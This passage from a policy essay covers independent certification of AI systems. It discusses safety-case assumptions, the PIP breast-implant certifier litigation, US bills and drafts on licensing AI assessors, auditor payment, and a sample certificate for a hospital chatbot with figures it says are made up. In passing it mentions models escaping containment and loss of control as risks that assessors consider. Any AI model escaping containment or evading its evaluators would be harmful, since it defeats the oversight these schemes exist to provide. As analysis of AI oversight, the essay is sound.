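Some of the technical obstacles to deep access are shrinking. AVERI, an auditing organisation that Brundage leads, ran a pilot in which an evaluator tested a model without revealing the test to the model's developer. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such a setup would let a certifier keep its questions secret even when the model runs on the developer's computers.

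### An argument with its assumptions written down

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, which a test result alone doesn't provide. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The hospital might claim that fewer than 0.5 percent of the chatbot's replies to adult patients are dangerous, with 3,000 graded replies as evidence. The argument would be that the testers drew the questions at random from a pilot, so the result should hold for similar patients.

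The argument fails if the assumption behind the word "similar" is false. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions behind tests meant to show that an existing model lacks dangerous capabilities: the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm, a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. The paper lists seven more for forecasts about future models, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the danger for someone to act.

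Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. If a developer can't justify an assumption, nobody should draw conclusions that go beyond the tests themselves, and regulators should halt development. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so this rule might stop most work on advanced models. Someone who opposes stopping that work can still accept the requirement to write the assumptions down. Writing them down takes little effort, and it has already worked on a small scale, when METR's checklist led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained its models.

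Lee and colleagues observe that many AI safety arguments are comparative because there is no stable right answer to measure against. The hospital might claim that the chatbot gives dangerous advice no more often than its nurse phone line. This helps a hospital choose between the two, but it assumes that someone has measured the nurses' error rate and that the rate is acceptable.

### What the certifier of the PIP implants answered for

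In 2010, French inspectors discovered that the breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was filling many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved their design and PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times, always with notice, but had not examined the implants or PIP's business records.

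After PIP went out of business, some patients sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000, arguing that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all necessary steps to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that the purpose of their work is to protect patients, but it left national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation. Schmitt lost her case in Germany. In 2021, the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

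TÜV Rheinland had certified a process and a design, but patients reasonably assumed that someone had also checked what was inside the implants. The EU has since required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device manufacturers at least once every five years.

The chatbot that answers patients could likewise differ from the one that was certified. A vendor might switch to a cheaper model after the assessment, and the hospital would see only the replies. To guard against this, the certifier could compare the installed files with the ones it tested, and occasionally send questions through the ordinary patient page without telling the vendor. The certificate should also state who can sue the certifier for careless work, so that a patient doesn't need ten years of litigation to find out.

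### Who may issue the certificate

US policymakers are now deciding who may assess the companies that build the most advanced models. Their schemes differ greatly in their requirements for assessors and in the possible consequences of a bad finding.

| Scheme | Who may assess | What a bad finding can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026 | Organisations that the Commerce Department has licensed | Commerce can suspend a model for 45 days, or for renewable periods of 90 days after a written finding |
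| Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October 2026 | Evaluators that register with Commerce and vouch for themselves | Commerce can ask a federal court to block a model |
| Illinois law, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors with suitable experience | The developer has to publish a summary of the audit |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Independent assessors, with no definition of who qualifies | The company's own staff address the risk, and an independent board committee oversees them |

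Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that this organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time. If it decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill went to House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

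The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require the government to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the required standard. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it. An assessor could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of system, argues that licensing competing organisations lets methods improve without a new law.

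Revoking an assessor's licence may come too late, though. Suppose a careless assessor approves ten models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of them causes one that year and the assessor keeps its licence. Regulators need a way to catch bad assessments before anyone is hurt, such as rechecking a random sample.

Applying the standard also requires judgement, because the test in the bill is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor could approve a riskier model because it was more useful, so a certificate under the bill wouldn't mean that the risk was low.

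Anthropic's draft would leave more to the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. To block a model, the government would have to make its own case in court, and the judge would not defer to the evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

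Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the draft's wording on overriding state laws imprecise and promised a revision. He also said the draft didn't include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and criticises in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

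The requirement to go to court is easier to defend than the lack of standards for evaluators. The government forced Fable 5 offline in June without giving details, so developers have some reason to want a judge involved. But court review protects them from arbitrary orders whether or not evaluators need a licence, and the public gains nothing from letting evaluators certify themselves.

How auditors are paid matters as much as licensing. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* notes that Arthur Andersen audited Enron while also working for it as a consultant. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the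 researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is easier to measure than catastrophic risk, but the experiment suggests that these changes can make auditors more honest.

Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluator could still depend on the developer for future work, as the Gujarat auditors did under the old system, when a factory could choose a different auditor the next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could end that dependence. In Europe, the think tank interface wants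 the EU's AI Office to accredit evaluators.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city, they found audit reports from only 18, partly because employers could decide whether the law covered their software.

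Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes two further concerns. Assessment rules could become "regulatory moats" that keep out smaller competitors, and industry proposals may miss harms to civil rights because they mostly concern catastrophes. They would also miss errors by the hospital's chatbot. Bad advice about a blood thinner can kill a patient, but the FRONTIER Act's assessors look only for risks to more than 50 people in one incident, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a hospital that read "independently verified" on the developer's website would learn nothing about the chatbot's medical advice.

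These rules may soon change. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that California's governor has asked for action within 30 days on bills that would require outside oversight of large developers.

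### The danger of false reassurance

A certificate can do harm if people relax their checks more than the evidence justifies. Suppose certification leads the vendor to halve the chatbot's dangerous replies, from 600 to 300 in every 100,000. Before, nurses checked 90 percent of replies, so 60 dangerous ones reached patients unchecked. If the hospital relies on the certificate and checks only 70 percent, 90 will reach patients unchecked.

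A study of website safety by the economist Benjamin Edelman suggests that seals can mislead. It found that sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe did little checking, so its seal appealed most to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. If evaluators compete to be undemanding, as Bullock fears, AI certificates could mislead in the same way.

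Refusing to certify chatbots doesn't make anyone careful. Hospitals will buy them anyway, and without a certificate they have only the developer's word. A certificate that defined a severe error and reported how many notes someone had checked would have been more useful to the Texas hospitals that used Pieces Technologies' products than the company's disputed error rate.

I think this reply defeats the case against having any certificates, but it doesn't justify every certificate. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a better sign of trustworthiness than TRUSTe's. The difference depends on whether the issuer checks anything and can refuse to certify. An AI certificate should also state its limits on the front page, since few people will read an annex.

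### A certificate for the hospital's chatbot

Suppose a group of hospitals runs a supervised pilot in which nurses correct any dangerous reply before a patient sees it, and hires an outside body to assess the results. The group could defend a certificate like this one, with made-up figures:

| Line | Text of the certificate | Why it is there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Version 2.4 of the chatbot, with the model, instructions and leaflets identified in the annex | Anyone can compare the installed files with the ones the certifier assessed |
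| Use | Written questions in English about medicines and symptoms, from adults who have gone home from hospital | The result may not hold for other uses |
| Exclusions | Children, dialysis patients, other languages and photographs, all of which go to a nurse | The pilot included too few of these cases |
| Requirement | With 95 percent confidence, fewer than 0.5 percent of replies are dangerous, meaning that they recommend something harmful or fail to send an emergency to emergency care | The hospitals set this limit before the pilot, so nobody could adjust it to fit the result |
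| Result | The certifier drew one question at random from each of 3,000 patients. Clinicians judged 2 replies dangerous, which puts the rate below 0.21 percent | One question per patient helps to keep the trials independent |
| Older patients | 600 of the patients were over 75. None got a dangerous reply, which puts their rate below 0.5 percent | A good average could hide a problem in this group |
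| Grading | The certifier hid 100 replies already known to be dangerous among the others, and the clinicians caught 94 | Clinicians miss things, and readers should know how often |
| Assumptions | Future patients will ask similar questions, and the nurse phone line will stay open. Nobody tested whether patients understood the advice | If any of this changes, the hospital knows what to recheck |
| Access | The certifier had the full logs and chose the sample. It took the vendor's word on how the developer trained the model | Readers can see where the certifier relied on trust |
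| Payment | The hospitals paid a fixed fee in advance. The vendor could correct facts but could not edit or block the findings | The vendor had no financial hold over the certifier |
| Validity | Six months, or until the model, instructions, leaflets or tools change, or nurses find five dangerous replies within two weeks | Each of these events could make the result out of date |
| Liability | The certifier is liable to the hospitals and their patients for negligence, and will publish any withdrawal on the same day | Patients know who answers for careless work |

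With two dangerous replies instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so the upper limit on the rate of dangerous replies is 6.3 divided by 3,000, or 0.21 percent. If the clinicians miss 6 percent of dangerous replies, the limit rises to about 0.22 percent, still well below the requirement.

A certificate that reports two dangerous replies need not put hospitals off buying a chatbot, though the vendor may complain that it will. Drug companies sell medicines with much longer lists of known harms, and doctors use those lists to decide who should take them. At 1,000 questions a day, a rate of 0.22 percent would mean about two dangerous replies daily. The certificate doesn't settle whether that rate is acceptable, but a hospital can make a sensible choice if it knows how often its own nurses make such mistakes.
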